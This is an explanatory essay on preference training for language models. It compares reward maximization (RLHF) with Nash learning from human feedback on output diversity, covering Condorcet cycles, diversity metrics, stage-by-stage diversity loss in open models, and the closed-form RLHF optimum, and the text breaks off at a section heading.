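# Do preference objectives that allow cycles keep language model outputs diverse where reward maximization collapses them?

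## Preference training and the claim to be tested

In preference training, developers adjust a language model toward answers that people like. The model is already fluent by this stage, having learned to predict text from a very large collection and, in most cases, to imitate a smaller set of example answers. People compare pairs of its answers, and an optimization procedure uses their choices to change what the model produces. The standard procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), reduces the comparisons to one score per answer and trains the model to score highly. Models tend to give a narrower range of answers after RLHF than before it. A group at Google DeepMind has proposed an alternative, Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF), which replaces the score with a game in which answers compete against one another. Several authors expect NLHF to preserve more of the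 range.

### From comparisons to a score

A language model assigns a probability to each answer it could give to a prompt, and the user reads one answer sampled from that distribution. Researchers call the distribution a *policy* and write π(y | x) for the probability of answer y to prompt x. The *reference policy*, π_ref, is the model before preference training.

Preference training usually uses comparisons because people recognize a good answer more easily than they can specify one in advance. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) make this point in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey that treats preference training as a kind of voting. Each comparison consists of a prompt, two answers and a mark on the better one. In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) used about 64,000 comparisons between summaries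 of Reddit posts to train a reward model, a second network that gives one number, r(x, y), for an answer y to a prompt x. Their reward model was a copy of the language model with an extra output for this number.

The link between numbers and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the chance of one answer beating another is

P(y ≻ y′ | x) = exp(r(x, y)) / [exp(r(x, y)) + exp(r(x, y′))]

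The probability that a person prefers one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. Equal rewards give 50%, and a gap of log 2 gives odds of 2 to 1. Fitting the reward model means finding the rewards that make people's choices most probable.

Under this assumption, the preference probabilities for two pairs among three answers determine the probability for the third pair, whatever people actually think about that pair. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024), which introduced NLHF, gives an example with three answers whose rewards are 0, log 2 and log 9. The second answer beats the first with probability 2/3, and the third beats the second with probability 9/11. The third must then beat the first with probability 9/10, because the odds multiply (2 × 4.5 = 9). The assumption also affects how disagreement is interpreted. If 60%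 of people choose one answer and 40% the other, the standard reading is a small gap in quality plus some noise. Halpern and colleagues object that the 40% may want something different.

With a reward model in hand, RLHF trains the policy to solve

maximize over π: E[r(x, y)] − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The expectation E is over prompts and over answers drawn from π. The second term is the KL penalty. Kullback–Leibler divergence is the average of log(π / π_ref) over the policy's own answers. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as the new policy puts more probability on answers the reference policy rarely gives. The coefficient τ sets the strength of the penalty; Kirk and colleagues used 0.05.

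When τ is positive, the best policy still gives some probability to every answer that the reference policy could give, so an RLHF policy is, strictly speaking, also a mixed policy. As τ shrinks toward zero, the probability concentrates on the answer with the highest reward. Theoretical claims that RLHF collapses where some other method does not are mostly about this limit, in which the penalty is weak and the optimization is thorough.

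### A game in place of a score

Munos and colleagues work from the percentages themselves. Their *preference function*, P(y ≻ y′ | x), is the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers y to y′. A network estimates it by taking in both answers at once, and the one constraint is that the two directions add up to 1. Policies can meet in the same way as answers. Draw one answer from each policy, put the pair to a random person, and average over many draws; the result is P(π ≻ π′), the chance that π wins. The NLHF objective is then

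π* = arg max over π of [min over π′ of P(π ≻ π′)]

The objective scores each candidate policy π by its win rate against the rival π′ that does best against it, then selects the policy with the highest score. Every policy has a win rate of exactly one half against a copy of itself, so no score can exceed one half, and von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 guarantees that some policy reaches it. That policy is the equilibrium, meaning that no other policy beats it more than half the time.

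In rock-paper-scissors, a policy that always plays rock has a worst match of zero, against paper. Playing each of the three a third of the time has a worst match of one half, and no other policy does as well. (Ecologists use the same game to model how competing species can coexist.)

In game theory, two strategies form a Nash equilibrium when neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. Here one policy serves as both players, and the second player exists only for the calculation, since the developer releases a single model. The equilibrium is a property of the preference function. It doesn't imply that the people who supplied the comparisons agree, or that a training run will reach it. Voting theorists knew the same object much earlier as the maximal lottery, a random choice among candidates that no other lottery beats on average.

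In practice NLHF has a KL penalty too, which applies to both players:

P(π ≻ π′) − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref) + τ · KL(π′ ‖ π_ref)

Munos and colleagues prove that this version has exactly one equilibrium. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), which recasts the game as one of successive moves, points out that when preferences cycle so that no answer has a majority over each of the others, the equilibrium has to mix answers even without the penalty (τ = 0). This makes the proposal interesting as a remedy for collapse, since RLHF without the penalty has nothing to spread its answers out.

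Koriyama and Liang (2026), in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, observe that guarding against a worst-case adversary makes NLHF more pessimistic than reward maximization. They doubt that such pessimism always suits fine-tuning a generative model.

### Majorities that run in a circle

The Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician, discovered that majorities can contradict themselves even when no individual voter does. Take three equal groups, each with a perfectly consistent ranking:

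| Group (one third of voters each) | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Groups 1 and 3 prefer A to B. Groups 1 and 2 prefer B to C. Groups 2 and 3 prefer C to A. Each of these majorities is two thirds, and together they form a cycle. No reward model can reproduce it, because A would need a higher reward than B, B a higher one than C, and C a higher one than A. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that cycles are also the only obstacle of this kind. Ties aside, a reward that ranks every pair the way the majority does exists exactly when the majorities contain no cycle. (Matching the percentages as well, as Bradley–Terry requires, is a taller order.)

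Real majorities would hardly be so even. Suppose instead that A beats B with 60%, B beats C with 70%, and C beats A with 55%:

| Share who prefer the row to the column | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 60% | 45% |
| B | 40% | 50% | 70% |
| C | 55% | 30% | 50% |

Again, this can happen even when each person's preferences are consistent. Twenty people produce exactly these figures if six rank the answers A > B > C, eight rank them B > C > A, three rank them C > A > B, and three rank them A > C > B. Bradley–Terry cannot produce these figures, because it would multiply the odds of 3 to 2 for A over B and 7 to 3 for B over C to give odds of 3.5 to 1 for A over C. A would then beat C about 78% of the time, but here it does so 45% of the time.

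### Allowing cycles and having them

The preference function's advantage so far is that it can represent cyclic preferences. Whether people's preferences over a language model's answers are actually cyclic is an empirical question, and choosing an objective that allows cycles does not create them.

Without cycles, the advantage in diversity disappears. In the earlier example of three answers with rewards 0, log 2 and log 9, the last answer wins 9/10 and 9/11 of its contests, and without a penalty both RLHF and NLHF always give it. Liu and colleagues show that whenever Bradley–Terry holds, the two objectives settle on the same answer as τ goes to zero. With other preferences that contain no cycle, they may settle on different answers, but each still settles on one. Some answer is then a Condorcet winner, which a majority prefers to every alternative, and the NLHF equilibrium gives only that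 answer. Koriyama and Liang find that even with the penalty in place, the NLHF policy is identical to an RLHF policy if the payoff for a pair of answers is a sum of one term for each answer.

When one response beats all the others, the size of its majorities does not affect the unpenalized equilibrium. In the example above, suppose C's share against A falls from 55% to 49%. A now beats both of the others, with 60% and 51%, so the equilibrium puts all its probability on A. The 49% who prefer C to A have no effect on the output. The method is therefore far from representing people in proportion to their numbers, though discussions of NLHF and minority preferences can give that impression.

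### Four kinds of diversity

A model asked ten times for a holiday destination may recommend Lisbon every time in different words. This diversity in wording is worth little for most purposes. Diversity in content across repeated samples would mean that some replies name other places. Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* that which differences count as content depends on the task. Ten solutions to a mathematics problem may use different strategies but should reach the same answer, whereas ten short stories should differ in plot or setting, not just vocabulary. Their test is whether a user would perceive two responses as meaningfully different.

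Diversity across prompts is a third kind. To measure diversity on a single prompt, Kirk and colleagues draw 16 answers to each of 500 prompts, measure the variety within each set of 16, and average the results. To measure diversity across prompts, they take one answer from each set and measure the variety among those 500 answers. A model that used the same tone and layout for every subject could do well on the first measure and badly on the second. In both cases they measure variety by the number of distinct short word sequences, how close the answers are in meaning according to a sentence-embedding model, and how often sentences from different answers contradict or imply one another.

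Finally, different models may resemble each other. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this similarity from repetition within one model. In its examples, two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote an identical motto for a self-help page, and DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, from unrelated companies, shared whole phrases in an advertisement for iPhone cases. Researchers dispute how general this similarity is. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) finds that much of the measured similarity comes from the responses answering the same prompt, although some remains after correcting for this.

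The NLHF objective directly affects diversity among repeated samples but has little bearing on other kinds of diversity. Its equilibrium is a distribution over answers to a given prompt, so repeated samples vary if the equilibrium is mixed. The samples vary in content if the answers A, B and C are different ideas, but only in wording if they are paraphrases of one idea. The objective contains no term for variety between prompts. It also would not make models differ from each other, since two companies that computed the same equilibrium from the same preferences would release the same mixture.

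### The claim

Munos and colleagues claim a diversity benefit only "in some situations". They imagine three types of people, each with one firm preference and otherwise indifferent. The first type prefers answer 2 to answer 1, the second prefers answer 1 to answer 3, and the third prefers answer 3 to answer 2. Suppose the types make up 30%, 35% and 35% of the population. A Bradley–Terry reward then ranks answer 1 slightly ahead, so the reward-maximizing policy always gives answer 1. If the first type becomes slightly more common than the other two, that policy switches to always giving answer 2. The equilibrium gives answers 1, 2 and 3 probabilities of 35%, 35% and 30%, which change only gradually as the population changes.

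Liu and colleagues prove that, under a model of random rankings, a Condorcet winner becomes less likely as the number of possible answers grows. They conclude that RLHF-trained models tend to collapse, whereas "NLHF is more likely to generate diverse responses". Getting from the theorem to that prediction about trained models requires five steps, each of which needs its own evidence.

1. *Reward maximization collapses outputs.* The narrowing has to be real, and it has to come from maximizing a reward, as opposed to, say, the earlier imitation of example answers.
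2. *Preferences over answers are cyclic.* They have to be so among the strongest answers, because a cycle among answers that all lose to some other answer leaves the equilibrium untouched.
3. *The equilibrium is then a mixture.* For the claim to matter to users, it should be a mixture of different ideas, with more than a token probability on each.
4. *Training reaches it.* The theorems describe the exact solution of a game, and a developer has a finite set of comparisons, a neural network and usually a KL penalty.
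5. *That mixture is the diversity people want.*

The last link depends on values as much as on mathematics, and the example with A, B and C already gives some reason to doubt it. Among the twenty people described earlier, A is the favorite of nine, B of eight and C of three. In a different group of twenty, nine people rank the answers A > B > C, five B > C > A, three C > A > B and three C > B > A. All the pairwise percentages are the same as before, so NLHF yields the same policy. But B is now the favorite of only five people and C of six, so no single mixture can match the first choices of both groups.

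## Measurements of diversity loss in trained language models

The case for NLHF starts from the premise that reward maximization makes a model's answers less varied. Most researchers who have studied this agree that trained models give less varied answers than their *base models*, which have only learned to predict text. They disagree about how much variety is lost, which stage of training causes the loss, and how much of the lost variety was worth keeping. Some of this disagreement arises because they measure diversity differently.

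### What the measures capture and miss

The simplest measures compare wording. BLEU, a score from machine translation, gives the share of a text's short word sequences that also occur in reference texts. Self-BLEU scores each sampled answer against the model's other samples, so a high average means repetitive wording. Early studies of RLHF relied on Self-BLEU. A related measure counts distinct word sequences and corrects for length. Both measures count paraphrases as different answers, so they can greatly overstate diversity. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, studied Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers released a copy from every stage of training. On creative-writing prompts, wording became more varied, with the distinct-sequence score rising from 0.23 for the base model to 0.80 for one of the finished models, even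 though the average distance in meaning between stories fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

Researchers usually measure distance in meaning with a sentence-embedding model, which turns each answer into a list of numbers. Two lists have a cosine similarity near 1 when the texts are close in meaning, and diversity is 1 minus the average similarity over all pairs. But a shared topic and format also raise similarity. Schaeffer and colleagues found a median similarity of about 0.11 between answers to unrelated prompts, but 0.70 to 0.72 between answers to the same prompt that expressed different ideas. This leaves only a narrow part of the scale for distinguishing answers to the same prompt. The Vendi score converts the same similarities into an effective number of distinct outputs, which is easier to read but has the same problem.

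Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads probability over the possible next tokens (words or pieces of words). It is zero when one token has all the probability and high when many tokens are about equally likely. Developers can track it during training with little extra computation, but it also counts variation in wording, such as a choice between "begin" and "start", that adds no new idea. Researchers also apply the entropy formula to the shares of different ideas in a sample of outputs. The exponential of the result is the effective number of ideas, which is 2 for two ideas at 50% each and about 1.4 for a split of 90% to 10%.

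Counting ideas requires a rule for when two answers are different. In *NoveltyBench*, Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) treat two answers as different if a user who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. A story retold with new character names doesn't count as different. They labeled 1,100 pairs by this rule and trained a classifier on 1,000 of them. It agreed with the human labels on 79% of the other 100. The classifier sorts a model's answers into groups, and the score is the number of groups. This measure comes closest to what users care about, but the classifier's errors make the counts rough. The score also ignores frequency, so nine copies of one answer and one of another score the same as five of each.

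Human judges can apply a standard suited to the task. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) asked 30 people per task to rate pairs of outputs on a four-point scale, comparing stories by plot, jokes by setup and punchline, and poems by style. Agreement between raters was high for stories (0.87) and jokes (0.86) but only moderate for poems (0.54). Such studies are small, and judges who see two outputs at a time cannot tell how often an idea would recur in a thousand samples. It is also unclear how well automatic measures match human judgments. Kirk and colleagues cite a 2021 validation study by Guy Tevet and Jonathan Berant as evidence that the measures they use agree well with human judgments of diversity, while *NoveltyBench* cites the same study as evidence that existing measures often agree poorly.

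### An early comparison of supervised tuning and RLHF

Kirk and colleagues compared two versions of a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, one after supervised tuning to imitate reference summaries of Reddit posts and the other after RLHF. GPT-4 judged the RLHF summaries better. But repeated summaries of a single post were much less diverse after RLHF, both in word sequences and in embedding distance. The rates of contradiction and entailment between summaries did not differ meaningfully. Diversity fell much less across summaries of different posts. Experiments with five sizes of another model, OPT, gave similar results.

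A control called best-of-16 draws 16 summaries from the supervised model and keeps the one with the highest reward, so it uses the reward model without any reinforcement learning. Across posts, the best-of-16 summaries were at least as diverse in wording and meaning as the supervised model's. The reward model therefore cannot explain all of the diversity loss across posts, and something in the reinforcement learning must have contributed.

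Two other results fit the usual account of collapse less well. On instruction following, initial experiments showed no meaningful difference in diversity between the supervised and RLHF models. Kirk and colleagues suspect that their measures are suited to short outputs and are distorted by the greater length of RLHF answers. When they strengthened the KL penalty toward the more varied supervised model, diversity on a single prompt fell instead of rising, and performance fell too. So a weak penalty can't be the whole explanation, at least in that experiment. Because the comparison began with the supervised model, it also did not measure any diversity that supervised tuning had already removed.

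### Sameness within and between models

By 2025 researchers were testing finished commercial models on everyday requests. *NoveltyBench* covers 20 models from 2024 and early 2025 on 1,100 prompts. In ten attempts at a prompt, GPT-4o gave 2.88 distinct answers on average and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave 1.76. Small models gave more distinct answers than large ones from the same family. Google's Gemma 2 averaged 5.66 at 2 billion parameters and 3.03 at 27 billion, and Meta's Llama 3 models averaged 6.74 at 1 billion and 3.20 at 405 billion.

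Zhang, Diddee and colleagues asked GPT-4o for the best car to get in 2023, and all five of the replies printed in their paper recommended the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid. Eight of the authors answered the same question and named eight different cars. On a set of 100 such prompts, this small group from one university gave more diverse answers than most of the models. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, though, that any one of those people would probably have named the same car every time. The benchmark leaves open whether a model should behave like one consistent person or like a crowd.

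In a larger study, Jiang and colleagues had 25 models each answer 100 open-ended requests 50 times. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. They then doubled the temperature (the setting for randomness) to 2 and used a sampling method meant to increase variety. Extreme repetition became rarer, but 61% of pairs of answers still had a similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Among all the models' answers to a request, the 50 most similar came from about eight models on average.

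These figures are hard to interpret. Schaeffer and colleagues obtained nearly the same average, 0.805, from 15 newer models made by Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. But between 20% and 32% of answer pairs with different ideas also exceed 0.8, so perhaps a third to a half of the original 61% would be expected even if no ideas were repeated. The count of eight models also has no clear baseline. It would be one if each model's answers were entirely distinct from the others', and about 22 if the models were indistinguishable.

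Labeling responses by the idea they express shows the concentration more plainly. Of 750 metaphors about time from the newer models, 80.5% compared time to a river, as did 90.2% of the responses that Jiang and colleagues had collected from 43 open models. These shares are high, but people have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, and nobody knows how often people today would do so if asked the same question. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to find out by collecting answers from crowdworkers, but abandoned the attempt because they suspected that most of the submissions came from language models.

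Word counts also provide evidence of sameness between models, without relying on embeddings. *CreativityNeuro* (2026) tested six open models by asking them for words as unrelated to one another as possible. On average, a model's ten most frequent words made up 25.5% of its output. "Galaxy", "quasar" and "xylophone" were among the 30 most frequent words in all three model families tested (Llama, Phi and Qwen), which come from different companies.

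According to *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026), Hamilton and Mimno traced one model's recurring stories about a character named Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in its post-training data, the material used after the base model was complete. If those stories are the cause, changing how preferences are scored would not stop the repetition.

### Loss by training stage

After supervised tuning, developers often use direct preference optimization (DPO), which has the same objective as RLHF but trains the policy directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. Many then add reinforcement learning on tasks such as solving equations or writing programs, where the reward depends on passing an automatic test rather than on human preferences.

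Karouzos and colleagues measured output diversity in 13 Olmo 3 models from successive training stages, using 15 tasks and 16 answers to each prompt. Supervised tuning trained the Think version on 2.3 million reasoning examples written by two other models, and the Instruct version on data from a broader set of sources. RL-Zero applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model. The table gives the change in embedding distance at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's distance.

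| Olmo 3 version | Supervised tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | Diversity remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7% | 93% |

Diversity fell most during supervised tuning in both full training sequences. DPO reduced it much more in Instruct than in Think, probably because Think had so little diversity left by then. The finished models were about equally narrow, with the equivalent of 1.8 distinct answers in a sample of 16, compared with 3.4 for the base model.

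The Instruct model's supervised tuning started from the Think model that had already lost 62% of its diversity, so the 38% is the loss that remained after training on broader data had restored some of it. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the composition of the data determines where the loss occurs. The comparison supports this only tentatively, because the starting point changed along with the data.

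RL-Zero keeps nearly all of the base model's diversity, but its output quality is much lower. Its variants solve 50% to 61% of a set of grade-school mathematics problems, compared with 93% for Think.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues found a similar pattern in Tulu 3, another open family, when they asked the 70-billion-parameter models to continue poems. The base model scored 45.4% on embedding diversity, which fell to 20.8% after supervised tuning and 10.8% after DPO. Supervised tuning removed 54% of the base model's diversity and DPO another 22%. But DPO also cut the remaining diversity by about half, so which stage seems more responsible depends on the baseline.

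The ranking of stages also varies with the measure. O'Mahony and colleagues (2024), in *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, found that supervised tuning and reward-based tuning affect the spread of next-token predictions and the variety of whole outputs in different ways. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that supervised tuning can bring a model's diversity closer to that of the target data, widening a model that is too repetitive or narrowing one that is too scattered. The large losses in Olmo 3 and Tulu 3 may therefore come more from their example answers than from imitation itself.

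The most informative experiments on reinforcement learning for checkable tasks hold the reward fixed. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems. Under the standard settings, entropy fell rapidly and the diversity of responses followed it closely. The training algorithm limits, or "clips", how far one update can change a token's probability. Raising the upper limit from 0.2 to 0.28, which let rare but successful tokens gain more, made entropy rise instead of fall. In a separate run, a bonus kept entropy near its starting level, and accuracy on a difficult mathematics competition still improved, ending higher than without the bonus. Training on less varied problems made the fall in entropy worse.

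This may not conflict with the 93% that RL-Zero retained, because the Qwen experiments track entropy during training on mathematics, while the Olmo figure is an average distance between final answers on 15 tasks. The models and training settings also differ.

The stage figures put a rough limit on how much diversity a new preference objective such as NLHF could preserve. If it replaced DPO in these training sequences, it could avoid DPO's share of the loss, which is between 4% and 23% of the base model's diversity. To do more, it would have to bring back answers that the supervised model had almost stopped giving. The Olmo preference data include pairs judged by GPT models, so Olmo's diversity losses do not come purely from human preferences.

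### A taste for the familiar

Preference data could favor narrow answers even if the optimization were perfect. Psychologists have found that people tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process. Zhang, Yu and colleagues call the resulting tendency in raters *typicality bias* and model it as an addition to the reward:

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α · log π_ref(y | x) + ε(x)

Here r_true is the answer's real merit, α is the strength of the bias, and ε is noise. The answer's log-probability under a base model is a proxy for how typical it is. Among answers of equal merit, a positive α makes RLHF raise the reference probabilities to a power greater than one, which makes the most typical answer more likely. For example, a power of 5 turns a 60% to 40% split between two answers into 88% to 12%.

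One test for a bias toward typical answers used HelpSteer, a public dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, people tended to find the more typical answer more helpful. The estimated strength of this bias, α, was 0.57 ± 0.07 with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B as the measure of typicality and 0.65 ± 0.07 with GLM 4.5.

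These effects are moderate. If the Bradley–Terry formula applied directly to the fitted values, an answer whose tokens were on average 20% more probable than its rival's would win about 53% of the time, and one whose tokens were 2.7 times as probable would win about 64% of the time.

It is less certain how much of this is bias. Two answers can be equally correct while one is clearer or better organized, and a base model may well give clear writing a higher probability. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) points out that text sampled to be improbable is often defective. Some of α could therefore reflect raters recognizing quality. In addition, the theory uses the probability of a whole answer, while the test uses the average per token, so one cannot simply put 0.57 into the formula and predict how far a model will collapse.

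If the account is right, however, it creates a problem for NLHF as well as for RLHF, because a bias that all raters share does not cancel out when their choices are combined. If several jokes are equally good but everyone leans slightly toward the more familiar one, the most familiar joke wins a majority against each of the others. That makes it a Condorcet winner, so the unpenalized NLHF equilibrium puts all its probability on that joke, even if the majorities are narrow.

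A shared bias can break up a cycle. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 55% of the time, the equilibrium gives each answer a third of the probability. Now suppose A is the most familiar of the three, and this multiplies its odds against each of the others by 1.3. A then beats B 61% of the time instead of 55%, and C 52% of the time instead of 45%. Because A now beats both, the equilibrium puts all the probability on A.

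Such near-ties are common on open-ended requests. Jiang and colleagues had 25 people judge each of 500 pairs of answers, and the judges often split almost evenly. Reward models' scores followed average human ratings less closely when answers were similar in quality or when people disagreed about them. A reward model may thus turn a near-tie into a clear preference that people don't have. NLHF would avoid that error if its preference function recorded the near-tie correctly.

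### Lost errors, longer answers and better prompts

Not everyone accepts that the measured loss is a loss to users. A base model's answers differ partly because many are wrong or off topic, and training is meant to remove those. To estimate how much of the loss this explains, Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity again among correct answers only, on tasks with checkable answers. On a test of following formatting instructions, 83% of the loss remained, so most of it was a loss of diversity among correct answers. The figure was 57% to 64% for mathematics, 38% for one set of programming problems, and under 10% for another, HumanEval. The structure of the HumanEval programs showed, however, that correct solutions had still become more alike.

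Stories cannot be checked this way. The finished Olmo models' stories beat the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons by a model judge, while the effective number of distinct stories in a sample of 16 fell from 6.9 to about 2.6. Most readers would probably accept some loss of variety in exchange for better stories, but we don't know how much of the lost variety consisted of good stories.

Other results also support measuring quality and diversity together. Shypula and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, found that preference-tuned models retain more diversity when only high-quality outputs are counted. In *NoveltyBench*, Zhang, Diddee and colleagues report a combined score out of 10 that credits new answers in proportion to their quality. The 1-billion-parameter Llama model gave the largest number of distinct answers but scores only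 2.81, while GPT-4o gave fewer than half as many and scores 3.27.

Thom Lake, Eunsol Choi and Greg Durrett argue in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (2025) that trained models write longer answers, and that one such answer may contain information a base model would have spread over several. Samples then resemble each other because each is more complete. For example, Schaeffer and colleagues found that 132 of the 750 responses in the time metaphor data listed several metaphors. Counting every metaphor in those lists gives an effective number of 6.2, but the responses that committed to a single metaphor have an effective number of only 1.9. Five of the 15 models produced most of the lists. Listing several options works well for suggestions but badly for a story, which needs one plot.

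Prompting recovers much of the lost diversity. In a method they call verbalized sampling, Zhang, Yu and colleagues ask the model for several responses at once, each with a probability. This raised diversity in creative writing by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1. On the Tulu 3 poems, the model after DPO kept 67% of the base model's diversity with this prompt, compared with 24% when asked for one poem at a time. Human raters' scores for the diversity of jokes also rose, from 1.83 to 3.01 on a scale from 1 to 4.

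The stated probabilities may contribute little, since simply asking for five jokes already gave 2.93. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) likewise finds that a plain request for all possible answers does about as well as verbalized sampling or better. When GPT-4o could list up to 100 answers to simple questions, the plain request covered 93% of the valid ones and the original verbalized-sampling prompt covered 78%. The important factor seems to be that the model's earlier answers are in its context. In *NoveltyBench*, three leading models roughly matched the diversity of the human writers when asked repeatedly for a different answer within one conversation. Paraphrasing the request, or telling the model to be original, helped only slightly.

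Rewording the prompt increased diversity more in Schaeffer and colleagues' tests, at least on some measures. With their most effective prompts, the share of the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the responses they could classify. The effective number of ideas rose from 3.3 to 4.0, but that increase could be due to chance.

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changes at inference time alone cannot restore the lost diversity, because switching off the Think model's reasoning did not restore it. But switching off reasoning is different from asking for several answers, and the prompting results show that much of the range survives in the trained model. Users who ask for only one answer will still usually get the most common one. Even so, prompting for several answers is an alternative to a new training objective, and it requires no retraining.

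### Separating the objective from everything else

To find out whether reward maximization itself causes collapse, an experimenter would train the same starting model on the same comparisons, with the same penalty and sampling settings, and change only the objective. None of the measurements above compares RLHF and NLHF this way. In the summarization experiments, the supervised model learned from reference summaries and the RLHF model from comparisons, so the data changed along with the method. The Olmo stages differ in data, method and starting point. Most of the models in *NoveltyBench* come from companies that disclose little about their training.

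Even the format of a prompt can affect measured diversity. Chat models receive their input in a template, with markers that separate the user's words from the model's. Yun, An and colleagues (2025) found in *The Price of Format* that these markers alone make answers to open-ended requests more alike, even at high temperature. Anyone who compares a base model without the template to a chat model with it will therefore attribute some of the template's effect to training.

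Optimizer settings can also account for differences in diversity. In experiments by Jin and colleagues, a small change to the clipping limit turned a fall in entropy into a rise, with the reward and the starting model unchanged. An NLHF model could easily come out more diverse than an RLHF model because of a difference in such settings, even with no cycle in anyone's preferences.

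## Why maximizing a learned reward concentrates answers

For any reward, reference policy and penalty, one policy solves the RLHF problem exactly. From its formula, we can calculate how narrow a model would become if training worked perfectly, and any further narrowing must have another cause. This calculation isolates the effect of the objective, which measurements of trained models cannot do.

### The optimal policy

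For a single prompt, the RLHF objective is the average of r(y) − τ log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) over the policy's own answers. Moving the reward inside the logarithm turns this into

−τ · Σ π(y) log[ π(y) / (π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/τ)) ]

Dividing the expression under π(y) by its sum over all answers, Z, makes it a probability distribution:

π\*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/τ) / Z

The objective then equals τ log Z − τ KL(π ‖ π\*). Z does not depend on π, and the divergence is zero only when π = π\*, so π\* is the optimal policy. It is also optimal for DPO.

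In the ratio between two answers' probabilities, Z cancels:

π\*(y₁) / π\*(y₂) = [π_ref(y₁) / π_ref(y₂)] · exp((r(y₁) − r(y₂)) / τ)

The trained policy's odds of giving y₁ rather than y₂ are the reference policy's odds multiplied by exp((r(y₁) − r(y₂))/τ), so they grow exponentially with the reward gap. Under Bradley–Terry, exp(r(y₁) − r(y₂)) is the odds that a person prefers y₁ to y₂, so the multiplier is those odds raised to the power 1/τ. Suppose there are only two answers, the reference policy gives them equally often, and 51% of people prefer the first. The trained policy then gives the first answer 51% of the time with τ = 1, 60% with τ = 0.1, and 98% with τ = 0.01. Without a penalty, it always gives the first answer. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) makes this point with the same 51% majority.

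A positive τ keeps every answer possible, but it can leave some answers far too unlikely to matter. Keeping every answer possible is therefore not enough to prevent mode collapse, although *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) concludes that it is. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) considers a reward gap of 0.1 and a τ of 0.001, which it describes as common. If the reference policy gives both answers equally often, the better one becomes more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other, so no user would ever see the other.

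The coefficient's effect depends on the scale of the rewards, since doubling every reward has the same effect as halving τ. Some developers adjust the coefficient during training instead of fixing it. According to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, the first project to apply RLHF to language models set a target for the divergence and used a controller to adjust the coefficient to stay near it. But a policy can lose much of its variety even when the divergence is modest. If the reference policy spreads its answers evenly over N ideas, a policy that keeps only one idea, with the same wordings as before, has a divergence of log N, which is about 1.1 for three ideas and 4.6 for a hundred.

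### Fitting rewards to a cycle

In the running example, A beats B 60% of the time, B beats C 70% of the time, and C beats A 55% of the time. No set of rewards reproduces these figures, so a Bradley–Terry fit can only approximate them. Munos and colleagues prove that the best fit reproduces each answer's average win rate against the answers sampled for comparison. If people compare all three pairs equally often, B wins 55% of its comparisons on average, A wins 52.5% and C wins 42.5%. The rewards that give these averages are about 0.07 for A, 0.13 for B and −0.20 for C.

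The fitted rewards match each answer's average win rate but reverse two of the three majorities. They imply that 48% of people prefer A to B, when 60% do, and that 57% prefer A to C, when only 45% do. B has the highest reward because it beats C by so much, even though it loses to A.

From a reference policy that gives each answer a third of the time, the RLHF optimum is as follows:

| KL coefficient τ | A | B | C |
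|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 38% | 27% |
| 0.1 | 33% | 65% | 2% |
| 0.01 | 0.1% | 99.9% | under 0.1% |
| No penalty | 0% | 100% | 0% |

B's reward is only 0.07 higher than A's, but with τ = 0.01 this is enough to make B about 800 times as likely.

The winner also depends on how the developer collects the data. Suppose people compare A with C only half as often as they compare the other pairs. Because A usually loses to C, its average win rate goes up. The fitted rewards become about 0.19 for A, 0.14 for B and −0.32 for C, and the unpenalized policy switches from always giving B to always giving A, although nobody's preferences have changed. Munos and colleagues prove more generally that when Bradley–Terry cannot represent the preferences exactly, the fitted rewards depend on which answers people were asked to compare. With unlimited data, a preference function would not have this problem.

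### Balanced and unbalanced cycles

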